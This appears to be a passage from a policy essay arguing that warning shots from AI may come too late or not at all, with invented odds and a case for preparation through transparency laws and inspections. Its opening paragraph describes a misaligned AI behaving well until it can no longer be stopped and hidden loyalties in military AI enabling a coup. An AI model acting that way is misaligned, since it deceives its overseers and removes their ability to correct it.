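Some existential catastrophes might have no smaller version. On Carlsmith's argument, a misaligned system that plans ahead may behave well until it can no longer be stopped. Less patient systems would reveal themselves earlier, but correcting them might only make the problem harder to see. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any event that people would recognise as a warning. A secret loyalty built into military AI might stay hidden until the day of the coup.

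A warning can also come too late to act on. In the June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusement to something far more powerful than people. If his later estimate of 6 to 12 months before a much worse incident is right, an ordinary legislative process started in September 2026 would probably finish after the danger had arrived.

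Suppose that each year there is a constant 20% chance of a warning shot and a constant 2% chance of an existential failure without one. The warning shot would come first in roughly 20 out of 22 cases, or 91%. If a warning shot has a 15% chance of leading to binding action, the figure used earlier, then the chance that one comes first and leads to binding action is only about 14%. These figures are invented, but they show why warning shots could be likely and still offer little protection.

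Preparation can improve those odds. When the political opportunity for a test ban came in 1963, negotiators could draw on five years of work. Amodei describes transparency laws and the collection of data on AI's effects as ways to prepare to react quickly later. Inspections, incident reporting and a tested method of measuring capabilities would serve the same purpose and could also reveal a danger that would never have produced a warning shot.
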